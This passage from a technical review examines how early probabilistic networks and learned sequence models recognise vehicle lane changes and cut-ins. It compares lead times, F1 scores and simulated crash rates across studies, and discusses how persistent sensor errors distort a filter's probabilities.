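Wang learned separate transition tables for the ego vehicle and the other car, and for left and right lane changes. In the recordings, left lane changes were mostly overtaking manoeuvres, with rising speed and a quick build-up of sideways movement, while right lane changes usually involved slowing down. Only the fragment for sideways movement was dynamic in this version, because the sensors failed to detect the vehicle ahead too often to support a dynamic fragment for it as well.

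Wang also tried giving a static network a forecast of the lateral offset, which a separate program calculated by fitting a straight line to the last five values.

| Classifier | Lane changes recognised, of 178 | False alarms, of 175 | Lead time before crossing | Lead time before touching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original static | 171 | 2 | 0.77 s | −0.23 s |
| Static, learned parameters | 175 | 0 | 1.05 s | 0.04 s |
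| Dynamic, learned parameters | 176 | 0 | 1.13 s | 0.10 s |
| Static with linear forecast | 177 | 7 | 1.40 s | 0.35 s |

Learning the parameters made recognition 0.28 seconds earlier without any time slices. The dynamic version made it a further 0.08 seconds earlier and recognised one more lane change, this time a cut-in. This is a better result than in 2016 because there were no extra false alarms. But 0.08 seconds is little more than one camera frame, and in the motorway example the gap shrinks by only about 0.6 metres in that time.

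The linear forecast gained much more, recognising lane changes 0.35 seconds earlier than the static network with learned parameters. The forecast offset is ahead of the car's present position, so the probability passes the threshold sooner. Information from earlier moments can therefore make recognition earlier if the system uses it to extrapolate. However, the forecast also caused seven false alarms in 175 sequences without a lane change.

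Extrapolating the output probability had a similar effect. Wang fitted an S-shaped curve to the recent probabilities and read off the value 600 milliseconds ahead. For example, if the probability rises along such a curve from 20 to 35 per cent over five camera cycles, the forecast for ten cycles later is 71 per cent, high enough to count as a recognised manoeuvre. A brief disturbance in the readings can cause the same rise, so Wang had to smooth the forecasts, which delayed them again. The dynamic network's lead time increased to 1.29 seconds, and the share of lane-keeping sequences it classified correctly fell to 98.4 per cent. For the static network with the linear forecast, the figures were 1.54 seconds and 88.6 per cent.

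Wang also tested a dynamic network learned almost entirely from data, without the intermediate layers. It recognised 99.4 per cent of lane changes, and Weidl gives its lead time as 2.13 seconds, the longest of all. But it was correct in only 55.2 per cent of the lane-keeping sequences. Lowering a classifier's threshold for reporting lane changes can always make recognition earlier, but it also tends to cause more false alarms, so a lead time is of little use without the false-alarm rate.

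Weidl's 2018 results repeat these figures, though the table labels the forecasting methods slightly differently. The figures are stronger evidence for learned parameters and trend forecasts than for time slices. Talluri and colleagues have since applied the dynamic network to simulated cut-ins, where success is measured mainly by collisions.

### Lead time before what?

Wang measured lead time both to the moment the side of the car touches the lane marking and to the moment the middle of the front bumper crosses it, about a second later. The original network recognised the manoeuvre 0.77 seconds before the bumper crossed the marking, which was 0.23 seconds after the side of the car touched it.

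Kasper and colleagues had used a third reference, the car's adaptive cruise control. In a 12-hour test drive, their static network recognised manoeuvres on average 0.605 seconds before the cruise control classified the other vehicle as relevant or no longer relevant. This figure depends on how slow the cruise control was, so it is not comparable to a lead time before crossing.

Smaller differences in definition matter too. Some researchers use the centre of the car instead of the front bumper. The centre is about 2.25 metres further back, so at 80 km/h it reaches the same point about 0.1 seconds later. Using the centre would add that much to every lead time, which is more than Wang gained from the dynamic network.

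The choice of recordings has an even larger effect. The original network's average lead time was 1.07 seconds in the 2016 test, before the road facts were added, and 0.77 seconds on Wang's recordings, even though both tests measured it to the front-bumper crossing. Wang's test set left out low-quality data and cars that touched or crossed the marking several times without completing a lane change, because there was no systematic way to label them. Those are some of the cases in which a real system would be most likely to brake needlessly.

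Performance was worse on the 12-hour drive, where the data were not selected in this way. The original network classified 812 of 968 manoeuvres correctly, or 84 per cent. It missed 114 and raised 42 false alarms. Later versions would probably have done better, but this result is a reason not to expect 99 per cent accuracy on the road.

### How do learned sequence models compare?

Most recent work on lane-change prediction uses models that learn from recorded trajectories. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, update an internal memory at each time step. Transformers compare all the moments in a recorded stretch with one another. Many studies use the same datasets, especially highD, which drones recorded over German motorways, and exiD, which covers busier sections with entries and exits.

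These studies usually report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of this score over the classes, usually keep lane, change left and change right. It is more informative than accuracy because most of the samples are lane keeping. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) reports accuracy of 99 per cent or more on highD, where its samples of lane keeping, left changes and right changes are in the ratio 29:1:1. A program that always predicted "keep lane" would be 94 per cent accurate on such data, but its macro F1 would be 0.32.

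*Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) combines a learned sequence model with physics-based features. The other paper's figures in the table come from LightGBM, a method based on decision trees.

| Study and data | Macro F1, 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion*, highD | 0.951 | 0.926 | 0.887 |
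| The same, exiD | 0.939 | 0.907 | 0.853 |
| *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, highD | 0.936 | – | 0.876 |
| The same, exiD | 0.900 | – | 0.782 |

The learned models are still fairly accurate 3 seconds ahead, when a typical car has barely begun to move sideways, so they presumably rely heavily on the surrounding traffic. The Daimler networks rarely gave that much warning. However, the first study found that sequence models on their own, especially the transformer, lost more accuracy at longer horizons than the combined model. Raw trajectories offer little stable evidence that early, which is consistent with the Daimler group's experience that adding a well-chosen cue can help more than giving the model a longer memory.

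*Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a longer history helps, by giving the same models 1, 2 or 3 seconds of data from highD. For lane changes within the next 3 seconds, the best transformer was 96.2 per cent accurate with 1 second of history and 96.7 per cent accurate with 2 or 3. For lane changes within 6 seconds, its accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.9 and then 82.8 per cent as the history grew longer. Longer histories also left fewer usable recordings for training, which may explain part of the fall. The input already included speeds, so a longer history could add little to a short one.

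De Cristofaro and colleagues reported 97 per cent accuracy "within 3 seconds", but the average warning was about 1.5 seconds. They chose a random moment between 0 and 3 seconds before each crossing, so some samples came just before it. The transformer began to miss lane changes between 2 and 3 seconds ahead, whatever the maximum interval in training.

Other studies report results for fixed times or separate intervals. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026), which uses a causal model, reports a macro F1 of 89.3 per cent between 3 and 4 seconds before the crossing and 80.9 per cent between 4 and 5 seconds. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (2026) reports F1 scores of 96 to 99 per cent for its three classes on highD, but at an anticipation time of zero, which gives no advance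 warning.

The Daimler test differs from most of the studies of learned models, in which the model makes one decision about each sample. Its networks produced a new probability for every camera frame and could recognise a lane change at any time before the crossing, so they had many chances both to succeed and to raise a false alarm. The 2016 dynamic network's precision and recall correspond to an F1 of 94.0 per cent, and the corresponding static network's to 94.3, but comparing either with the 95.1 per cent for 1 second ahead on highD would be meaningless.

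The mix of samples also differs. De Cristofaro and colleagues used equal numbers of lane-keeping and lane-change samples. With 2 seconds of history, their transformer wrongly predicted a lane change in 44 of 1,651 lane-keeping samples, and 97 per cent of its predicted lane changes were correct. If the same error rates applied to the 29:1:1 mix, about 71 per cent of its predicted lane changes would be correct.

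A fair comparison would run the Bayesian networks and the learned models on the same recordings, with the same reference event and false-alarm rate. It would also need data from a car's own sensors. Drones film from above, so lorries don't hide the vehicles behind them, and the view doesn't get worse with distance from the ego vehicle as a windscreen camera's does.

The accuracy of learned models also depends on where their training data came from. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer trained on German motorway traffic was 85.4 per cent accurate on other German recordings and 71.9 per cent on recordings from Hong Kong. A transformer trained on Hong Kong data reached only 75.6 per cent there, so using the German model accounted for 3.7 points of the 13.5-point drop. The rest suggests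 that the Hong Kong traffic was harder to predict. Training on both sets gave 86.3 per cent in Germany and 76.0 per cent in Hong Kong, slightly better than the local model in each place.

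## Does earlier recognition prevent collisions?

The Daimler tests measured how early a network recognised a lane change, but no car braked in response. In 2025, Talluri and colleagues let a dynamic network trigger the ego vehicle's brakes in thousands of simulated cut-ins and counted the collisions. At high speed, the ego vehicle crashed in 9.22 per cent of the runs with the network, 25.30 per cent with the driver model that the network extends, and 10.62 per cent with the best of the other models. At low speed, two models without any network did better.

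### Three checks, ten times a second

The simulator, JRC-FSM, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and updates the traffic every 0.1 seconds. One of its models represents a careful driver using one function that checks whether the situation is safe and another that brakes if it is not. Talluri and colleagues rebuilt the safety check as a network with 15 time slices and apparently left the braking function unchanged.

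The network has three parts. Lateral evidence is the probability that the other car is changing lanes. Lateral safety depends on whether the two cars have any sideways clearance after subtracting half of each car's width. Longitudinal safety depends on whether the time-to-collision exceeds 2 seconds. The network also uses its simple forecast of the crossing time.

Only the lateral evidence is a graded probability. Both safety checks return either 0 or 1, so a time-to-collision of 1.99 seconds counts as certainly unsafe and one of 2.01 seconds as certainly safe, even if the measurement is noisy. Talluri and colleagues do not give the level of lateral evidence at which braking starts, and they leave a probabilistic reaction function for future work. The study therefore tests an earlier trigger for a fixed braking rule rather than a system that weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm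 of a crash.

The lateral evidence is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for lateral speed $V$ and one for lateral offset $y$:

$$P(\text{LE})=\frac{0.062}{0.062+e^{8.945V}}\cdot\frac{3.386}{3.386+e^{7.313y}}$$

A negative speed means that the car is moving towards the ego vehicle. At −1.0 metres per second and an offset of 0.2 metres, the speed factor is 0.998 and the offset factor 0.440, so the lateral evidence is 0.44. More values follow from the same formula:

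| Offset | Lateral speed −0.3 m/s | Lateral speed −1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 37% | 77% |
| 0.2 m | 21% | 44% |
| 0.5 m | 4% | 8% |
| 1.6 m | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The speed factor is almost 1 at 1.0 metres per second, so a car that swerves at 1.8 metres per second produces practically the same lateral evidence at a given offset as one moving sideways at 1.0. The researchers fitted the curve to sample data with the ego vehicle at 100 km/h and the other car at 60, then used it for ego speeds from 10 to 130 km/h. That may be harmless, since the formula contains only lateral quantities, but drivers probably change lanes differently in slow traffic.

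The last row of the table is puzzling, because 1.6 metres is the sideways distance between the two cars at the reference point of every test run. If $y$ is the distance between the cars, as the paper defines it, the network has almost no lateral evidence until the other car is very close. Yet Talluri and colleagues report that it recognises a lane change at least 1.5 seconds before the careful-driver model. Perhaps the program instead uses the offset from the lane marking, as the Daimler networks did. Otherwise, most of the early warning must come from another part of the system, such as the extrapolated crossing time.

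### What the other models do

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator and its four older models. The motorway example, in which a vehicle at 110 km/h is 25 metres behind one at 80 km/h, with a time-to-collision of 3.0 seconds, shows how these models differ.

In the careful-driver model from UN Regulation No. 157, the other car can wander 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, and the driver perceives a risk once it has moved another 0.72 metres. During the 0.75-second reaction time that follows, the ego vehicle slows at only 0.4 metres per second squared. Braking then builds up to 7.59 metres per second squared within 0.6 seconds, but only if the time-to-collision is below 2 seconds. In the example, the driver would not brake hard yet.

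The regulation also contains a rule for when an automated car must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in:

$$\mathrm{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 is the assumed deceleration in metres per second squared and 0.35 seconds is the delay. For a closing speed of 8.3 metres per second, the time-to-collision limit is 1.04 seconds. The simulator uses this rule to model a second driver, who brakes when the other car is 0.3 metres inside the ego vehicle's lane and the time-to-collision has fallen to the limit. At that closing speed, the driver would wait until the gap was 8.7 metres.

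Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, developed by Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, defines a safe distance in each direction. The ego vehicle has to respond when both distances are too short. The safe following distance is

$$d=u\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(u+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{u_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $u$ is the ego vehicle's speed, $u_f$ the other car's speed, $\rho$ the reaction time and $a$ the acceleration that the ego vehicle might still apply during it. The last two terms are the braking distances of the two cars at decelerations $b$ and $b_f$. With the simulator's settings (0.75 seconds, 3 metres per second squared for $a$, and 6 for both decelerations), the safe distance in the example is 72 metres, nearly three times the actual gap.

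The fuzzy safety model, which Mattas and colleagues proposed themselves, first checks whether the paths will meet. It compares the time the other car needs to close the sideways distance with the time the ego vehicle needs to get past. In the example, the sideways distance is 1.1 metres if the ego vehicle is in the middle of its lane, so a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second closes it in 2.2 seconds. The ego vehicle needs about 4 seconds to get past, so there is a risk of collision. The model then brakes harder the further the gap falls short of a safe one. Here it would brake at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, when the careful-driver model, which brakes only in an emergency, would not yet have braked.

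### Crash rates

Each test run is one combination of gap, sideways speed and the two forward speeds. At high speed, the gaps go up to about 120 metres in steps of 2, and the sideways speeds from 0.1 to 1.8 metres per second in steps of 0.1. That makes 1,080 runs for each pair of forward speeds. Talluri and colleagues report these shares of runs that ended in a crash:

| Model | Low speed (ego up to 60 km/h) | High speed (70 to 130 km/h) |
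|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | 23.40% | 25.30% |
| Regulation 157 rule | 14.14% | 20.43% |
| Fuzzy safety model | 5.66% | 11.75% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 5.52% | 10.62% |
| Dynamic network | 6.81% | 9.22% |

With the network, the ego vehicle had 64 per cent fewer crashes at high speed than with the careful-driver model. It had 13 per cent fewer crashes than with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety at high speed, but 23 per cent more at low speed. In the runs at 70 against 10 km/h, Talluri and colleagues found that the network prevented many of the driver model's crashes without causing new ones.

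The baseline figures are reliable. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, had already run the four older models with the same code. Their results are within 0.3 percentage points of those in the table for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the fuzzy safety model, and within about 2 points for the careful driver.

Alms and colleagues added a fifth model, the ordinary adaptive cruise control from the traffic simulator SUMO, which uses a simple braking rule and no probabilities. SUMO sends the following car notice of a lane change as soon as it starts, so the cruise control responds without any delay for recognition. It crashed in 9.91 per cent of the high-speed runs and 3.33 per cent of the low-speed ones, about as often as the dynamic network at high speed and half as often at low speed. No real car has such perfect information, but the result supports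 the idea that early recognition prevents crashes. It also suggests that the network's reaction at low speed could be improved.

These percentages come from a grid of test cases and are a poor measure of the risk on a road. The grid gives a gap of 1 metre the same weight as one of 119 metres, although drivers rarely cut in 1 metre ahead of a faster car. The percentages also depend on the range of gaps tested. The careful-driver model crashed in 41 per cent of runs at 60 against 10 km/h, but in 34 per cent at 90 against 10 km/h, which is harder. This is probably because the low-speed tests stop at a gap of about 60 metres, while the high-speed tests include many easy runs with longer gaps.

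Talluri and colleagues give separate results for four pairs with a slow car cutting in:

| Ego vehicle / other car | Careful driver | Regulation 157 rule | Fuzzy safety model | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Dynamic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 10 km/h | 21.75% | 12.52% | 4.90% | 5.27% | 6.78% |
| 60 / 10 km/h | 41.24% | 28.63% | 13.56% | 13.56% | 11.86% |
| 90 / 10 km/h | 33.89% | 29.81% | 15.74% | 14.35% | 11.48% |
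| 130 / 10 km/h | 38.80% | 42.96% | 38.15% | 32.31% | 26.30% |

The network's advantage grows with the difference in speed. In the hardest case, it had 284 crashes in 1,080 runs, 65 fewer than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. But at speeds of 30 and 10 km/h, it had 72 crashes, 20 more than the fuzzy safety model.

### When a few tenths of a second decide

One run shows how earlier braking can prevent a crash. The ego vehicle was travelling at 90 km/h when a car travelling at 10 km/h cut in 41 metres ahead, moving sideways at 1.7 metres per second. With the network, the ego vehicle started slowing at 0.5 seconds and avoided the collision. With Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the fuzzy safety model, it started slowing at 1.3 seconds and crashed.

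Braking away the 22.2 metres per second difference in speed at 7.59 metres per second squared, with 0.6 seconds to build up full braking, uses 39 metres of the gap. According to Mattas and colleagues, the test reaches its nominal gap when the other car reaches its full sideways speed. At their lateral acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, this happens 1.1 seconds after the car begins to move sideways. Hard braking therefore has to start within about 1.2 seconds of that first movement, and starting at 1.3 seconds is just too late.

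The network's vehicle starts to slow after 0.5 seconds, although the driver model that the network extends has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. If the 0.5 seconds are measured from the first sideways movement, the vehicle did not wait the full reaction time. The early slowing may be only the slight deceleration as the simulated driver's foot leaves the accelerator. But if it was braking, the network had a shorter delay than its competitors, and some of the prevented crashes are due to faster reactions rather than better recognition.

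When a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h approaches one travelling at 10 km/h, the same braking needs 83 metres, or 2.5 seconds of time-to-collision. If a rule allows hard braking only below 2 seconds, braking starts too late, even if the driver recognised the cut-in long before.

Earlier braking can also cause a collision. If the other car moves sideways slowly enough, the ego vehicle gets past before their paths meet. Alms and colleagues derive the limit

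$$V_y<\frac{d_y\,\Delta v}{d_x+\ell_1+\ell_2}$$

where $V_y$ is the other car's sideways speed, $d_y$ the sideways distance, $\Delta v$ the closing speed, $d_x$ the gap, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ the lengths of the cars. For a closing speed of 80 km/h, a gap of 20 metres, a sideways distance of 1.6 metres and cars 4.3 metres long, the limit is 1.24 metres per second. If the other car comes over at 1.0 metres per second, an ego vehicle that keeps its speed gets past, while one that brakes may still be alongside when the other car arrives. Mattas and colleagues found such crashes with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The fuzzy safety model avoids them because it checks first whether the ego vehicle will get past.

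### Tables that do not agree

The study's figures conflict in several places. One table lists crash-avoidance rates for the network of 95.4, 94.5, 96.7 and 96.0 per cent at ego speeds of 70, 90, 110 and 130 km/h. These correspond to crash rates of 3.3 to 5.5 per cent, so the average cannot be the 9.22 per cent reported for the same range of speeds.

The figure for 130 km/h also conflicts with the results for single pairs of speeds. In the simulator's standard high-speed test, the other car travels at 10, 40, 70 and 100 km/h. The crash rate at 10 km/h is 26.30 per cent, so the average over the four speeds would be at least 6.6 per cent even with no crashes at the other three. The avoidance table implies 4.0 per cent. The table's figures may come from a different selection of runs, but the paper does not describe one. The 9.22 per cent figure is safer because it is less favourable to the network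 and also appears in the paper's conclusion.

The same table reports the average minimum time-to-collision, a measure of how close the cars came to crashing. At 70 km/h, it lists 3.00 seconds for the careful-driver model and 1.00 second for the network, with the difference listed as a 2.00-second improvement. As printed, these figures mean the cars came much closer to a collision with the network, but the two columns are probably swapped. In another table, for speeds of 90 and 10 km/h, the average was longer with the network, at 2.08 seconds compared with 1.50.

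Even with the right labels, this average is a poor measure of safety. Suppose one model avoids a crash in 60 runs, with an average minimum of 2.0 seconds, and a better model avoids a crash in those 60 runs and in 12 harder ones, where the average minimum is 0.5 seconds. If the average leaves out crashes, the better model's figure is lower, at 1.75 seconds. This may be why the network had the lowest average of the five models (1.91 seconds) at 130 against 10 km/h, although it had the fewest crashes.

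The apparent misprint in the time-to-collision formula, which divides by a difference in positions instead of speeds, is potentially more serious. In the motorway example, with cars 4.5 metres long, the printed formula gives 25 / (−29.5), or −0.85, instead of 3.0 seconds. The result is negative for every car ahead, so the check always returns "unsafe".

The program probably uses the right formula, since the paper lists both cars' forward speeds among the network's variables and Raiyn divides by the speed difference in a very similar check. But if the program contains the same error, the 2-second limit never applies, and the network can brake as soon as the lateral parts allow it. The crash rates would not reveal the error, because every test run contains a cut-in and needless braking is not penalized. Only the code, or a test with cars that stay in their lanes, could show whether the program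 has the error.

### The sideways cue or the memory?

Talluri and colleagues did not test a static version of their network, so they could not separate the effect of the lateral cue from the effect of linking time slices. The other models allow a rough comparison. The fuzzy safety model looks ahead from the current positions and speeds at each step and has no network of past moments. At high speed, its crash rate was 13.6 percentage points below the careful driver's, which is 84 per cent of the network's 16.1-point reduction. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety achieved 91 per cent of that reduction. At low speed, both models improved on the careful driver by more than the network did.

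The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in more than their memory. The fuzzy safety model brakes at 6 metres per second squared at most, compared with 7.59 for the network, so with equal brakes its results would probably have been closer to the network's. Still, little of the difference in these figures can be due to the time slices, which fits their small effect on lead time in the Daimler recordings.

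The network also has little need for memory in this simulator, because the cars follow smooth, predetermined paths and the network appears to receive their positions and speeds without measurement error. A fair test would add realistic noise and harmless drifting, and run the network once with its links between time slices and once without them. *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges*, by Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, uses a similarly idealized design for a related comparison between cars that respond at the start of a cut-in and cars that respond only when the other vehicle crosses the lane boundary.

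### How careful is the careful driver?

The network's largest gain is over the careful-driver model, so it matters how well that model represents a careful driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the model on 38 real cut-in near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers. They reconstructed each near-crash from video and radar and replaced the real driver's braking with the model's. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a collision.

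The careful-driver model reacted in 34 cases and braked later than the real driver in 27 of them. The median delay was 0.5 seconds. It crashed in three cases where the real drivers had avoided a crash, all of which involved fast sideways movement. Olleja and colleagues attribute this to its fixed reaction time and its reliance on the car's position in the lane, which ignore how quickly the other car is moving over. Most of the real drivers (63 per cent) had braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane.

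These volunteers were not selected for skill, and two thirds of those in the sample were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think they were average drivers or somewhat less safe than average, so a model that brakes later than they did is easy to outperform.

The simulator may make its driver model even easier to outperform. As Olleja and colleagues describe the regulation, its driver model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk after the other car leaves its wandering zone. Mattas and colleagues instead use a distance of 0.72 metres, which a car moving sideways at 1.8 metres per second covers in 0.4 seconds, but a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second covers in 1.44 seconds. If these descriptions are accurate, the simulated driver notices a slow cut-in about a second later than the regulation's driver, and a competing model gains that second without recognising anything early.

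The fuzzy safety model is a stronger comparison, but it has the opposite weakness of sometimes braking too early or unnecessarily. In the 38 near-crashes it had no collisions and braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues report that in an earlier test on everyday motorway traffic, it also often braked for cars that never crossed the marking. Talluri and colleagues' test could not detect this kind of braking in any of the five models.

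### What a quarter of a second is worth in real crashes

*Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes* (Solin, 2025), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, provides more direct evidence on the value of early recognition. Solin replayed 48 real cut-in crashes from Volvo's accident database with an idealised ego vehicle that could only brake. In one version, the vehicle braked at the first sign of the cut-in, which Solin had marked by hand. In the other, it braked when a simple rule based on sideways speed and acceleration detected the cut-in, on average 0.25 seconds later.

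| Braking | Crashes avoided, braking at the first sign | Crashes avoided, braking on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g at once | 39 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| 0.3 g for 0.5 s, then 1 g | 35 of 48 | 28 of 48 |
| 0.2 g for 0.75 s, then 0.9 g | 30 of 48 | 27 of 48 |

Braking at the first sign prevented three to seven more crashes than the rule did, or 6 to 15 per cent of the total. Part of the difference comes from two cut-ins that the rule missed. Also, nobody could have identified the first sign at the time, because Solin marked it knowing the car's later path. Even so, a fraction of a second clearly matters in real crashes. In the Daimler project, adding time slices to a network with learned parameters gained 0.08 seconds, which would help much less but probably still a little.

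How hard the car braked mattered at least as much as when it started braking. With detection by the rule, the hardest braking prevented seven more crashes than the gentlest. Nine crashes were unavoidable even with 1 g braking from the first sign. In all nine, the other car was not completely ahead when it began to move over, or the ego vehicle's front did not hit it.

Side-by-side cut-ins made up 35 of the 48 crashes in Solin's sample. The careful-driver model and the fuzzy safety model prevented none of them, because both respond only to cars ahead. In the other 13 crashes, the careful-driver model prevented 5. The fuzzy safety model prevented 9 and braked too early for a fair comparison in another 2. The JRC-FSM tests start with the other car at least 1 metre ahead, so a good result on them is weak evidence of how a model handles side-by-side cut-ins.

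### Other tests and later work

Few other tests of dynamic networks in traffic include automatic braking. The closest is Hamlet and Crane's stop-sign simulation, which has the same limitation as the cut-in study because the weaker system used a different inference method and was also allowed to react at different times. In Lefèvre and colleagues' road trials, the drivers did the braking.

In *Situation Assessment in Tactical Lane Change Behavior Planning for Automated Vehicles*, Ulbrich and Maurer used a dynamic Bayesian network to decide whether the automated car itself should change lanes. They tested it in simulation and in real traffic. If the network's output is uncertain, the car can stay in its lane, but it has no similarly safe default when another vehicle is moving into its path.

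Later work on cut-ins has mostly taken other approaches. Raiyn's 2025 system combines fixed safety rules with deep learning and can recommend a lane change when braking is not enough. The fuzzy safety model remains the main tool at the Joint Research Centre. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) used it to plan, carry out and analyse cut-in tests beyond those in Regulation 157.

Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) extended one of the regulation's reference models so that it can steer into another lane as well as brake. This produced more demanding benchmarks, especially for rear-end collisions at large speed differences. In one such case, the pair at 130 and 10 km/h, braking alone takes 83 metres, and each tenth of a second of earlier recognition adds only 3.3 metres.

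## When are the network's probabilities wrong?

In the cut-in simulations, the network apparently received exact positions and speeds. On a road, where lane markings may be worn, vehicles hidden and drivers unlike those in the training data, the same calculation can produce a confident but wrong probability. In the worked example of filtering, three high readings of sideways speed raised the probability of a cut-in to 93 per cent. If the second and third readings only repeated an error in the first, the correct figure would be about 23 per cent.

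### Errors that last for several frames

The filter treats errors in successive readings as independent, so each high reading multiplies the odds of a cut-in by seven. If the second and third high readings come from the same misread lane marking as the first, they add no information, and only the prediction step should change the belief, from 22 to 23 per cent.

Weidl and colleagues assume that sensor noise follows a bell curve centred on zero, so it averages out over time. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists random jumps and bounded bias alongside noise as common perception errors, and a bias does not average out. Many real errors lie in between and fade slowly:

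$$e_t=\rho\,e_{t-1}+w_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the error at time $t$, $\rho$ is the share of the previous frame's error that carries over, and $w_t$ is fresh noise. Suppose the offset readings have a typical error of 10 centimetres and the car holds a steady position. If the errors were independent, the average of 17 frames would have a typical error of 2.4 centimetres. With $\rho=0.9$ it is 7.7 centimetres, so averaging 17 frames reduces the error less than averaging two independent ones would.

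Repeated position errors can also create a false speed. An offset error that grew by 3 centimetres per 60-millisecond frame would look like the drift of 0.5 metres per second in the motorway example. *The missing link* (2021) describes a more dangerous case, in which repeated errors in an oncoming car's position give the wrong speed and lead to a hazardous left turn.

Missed and false detections can also persist across frames. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a distant car that a lidar detector misses for three frames. Suppose the tracker had put the probability that the car exists at 99.9 per cent. If it assumes that misses are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance, that probability falls to 11 per cent. If it allows for persistent misses, the probability falls only to 87.5 per cent. In their example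 of a false detection, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together look like a vehicle. The detector gives each sighting only a 15 per cent chance of being real, but under the example's assumptions, four sightings in a row raise the tracker's probability that the vehicle exists to 99.8 per cent.

The remedy is to model the error as a hidden variable linked from one time slice to the next. Murphy suggests such a link for a broken sensor. For the cut-in example, we assume a fault affects a tenth of all frames and always produces a high reading. Without the fault, a car keeping its lane always gives a low reading, and a car cutting in gives a high one two times out of three. These numbers reproduce the original sensor model, so only the persistence of the fault changes the result.

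| Chance that a fault continues into the next frame | After 1 high reading | After 2 | After 3 | First above 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 22% | 67% | 93% | 2nd reading |
| 50% | 22% | 29% | 38% | 7th reading |
| 90% | 22% | 19% | 18% | Never |

Allowing for lasting faults slows the response to real cut-ins. If a fault has a 50 per cent chance of continuing, the network recognises a cut-in half a second later, and the gap in the motorway example shrinks by another 4.2 metres. If the chance is 90 per cent, no run of high readings is enough to identify a cut-in, because a lasting fault explains the readings at least as well. The network then needs evidence that does not depend on the same lane marking, such as a radar track of the car.

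Motro and Ghosh measured the benefit of modelling false and missed detections on ten recorded scenes, using a tracking score that penalises misses, false objects and confused identities. With a strong lidar detector, explicitly tracking possible false objects raised the score from 81.4 to 86.6. Modelling persistent misses added only 0.2 points, perhaps because the tracker already accounted for vehicles hidden behind others. They still treated position errors as independent from frame to frame, so they did not test whether modelling persistent errors would help with a biased lane offset.

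An average detection rate does not show how long errors last, so that has to be estimated too. A detector that finds a car in 90 per cent of frames may miss it in one frame out of every ten, or for one full second in every ten. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the long gap may matter more to a moving car than the average rate does. *PEM* (2023) learns separate detection probabilities for objects that were detected one step earlier and objects that were not. It divides the surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, with four levels of visibility and seven parameters for each combination. This gives 3,360 parameters out to 100 metres, so where a zone has little data, the method has to use information from neighbouring zones.

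### Manoeuvres with a typical length, drivers with changing habits

If the state doesn't record how far a manoeuvre has progressed, the Markov assumption makes the network assign too much probability to very short manoeuvres. In the worked example, 5% of cut-ins would last only one 0.1-second step.

Murphy describes replacing the state with a chain of identical states, a correction that adds little computation. With four "cutting in" states, each continuing with probability 0.8, the average duration is still 2 seconds, but no cut-in can be shorter than 0.4 seconds, and the most probable durations are 1.5 and 1.6 seconds. The model grows from two states to five. A more flexible correction adds a counter for the remaining duration, which turns the network into a semi-Markov model. Murphy shows that this model's computing time grows in proportion to the longest duration allowed, so allowing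 manoeuvres of up to 6 seconds takes about 60 times as much computation as the simple model.

The stationarity assumption fails when the same driver behaves differently in rain, or when different drivers are on the road. Kalantari and colleagues cite studies in which harsh braking was more frequent in towns than on rural roads or motorways. They warn that assuming behaviour is the same across drivers and over time can lead to miscalibrated alerts. Country matters as well, though the difference between countries only slightly reduced the accuracy of the German-trained lane-change transformer in Hong Kong.

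A switching model has a separate transition table for each traffic regime. If the regime is hidden, the network has to infer it from the traffic, so for the first seconds after a change it will mostly use the wrong table. Observable conditions are easier to handle. Kalantari and colleagues use wiper activity as a sign of rain or poor visibility, and a map could supply the distance to the next exit. But every additional condition divides the training data further, and some combinations, such as heavy rain near an exit at night, may hardly occur in the data.

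### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Experts set the original Daimler parameters by hand to reflect the lane changes they expected. The table shows the effect of changing one such parameter, the probability that a driver who is keeping lane begins a cut-in at the next step. Everything else in the worked example stays the same, and each row starts after a long run of low readings.

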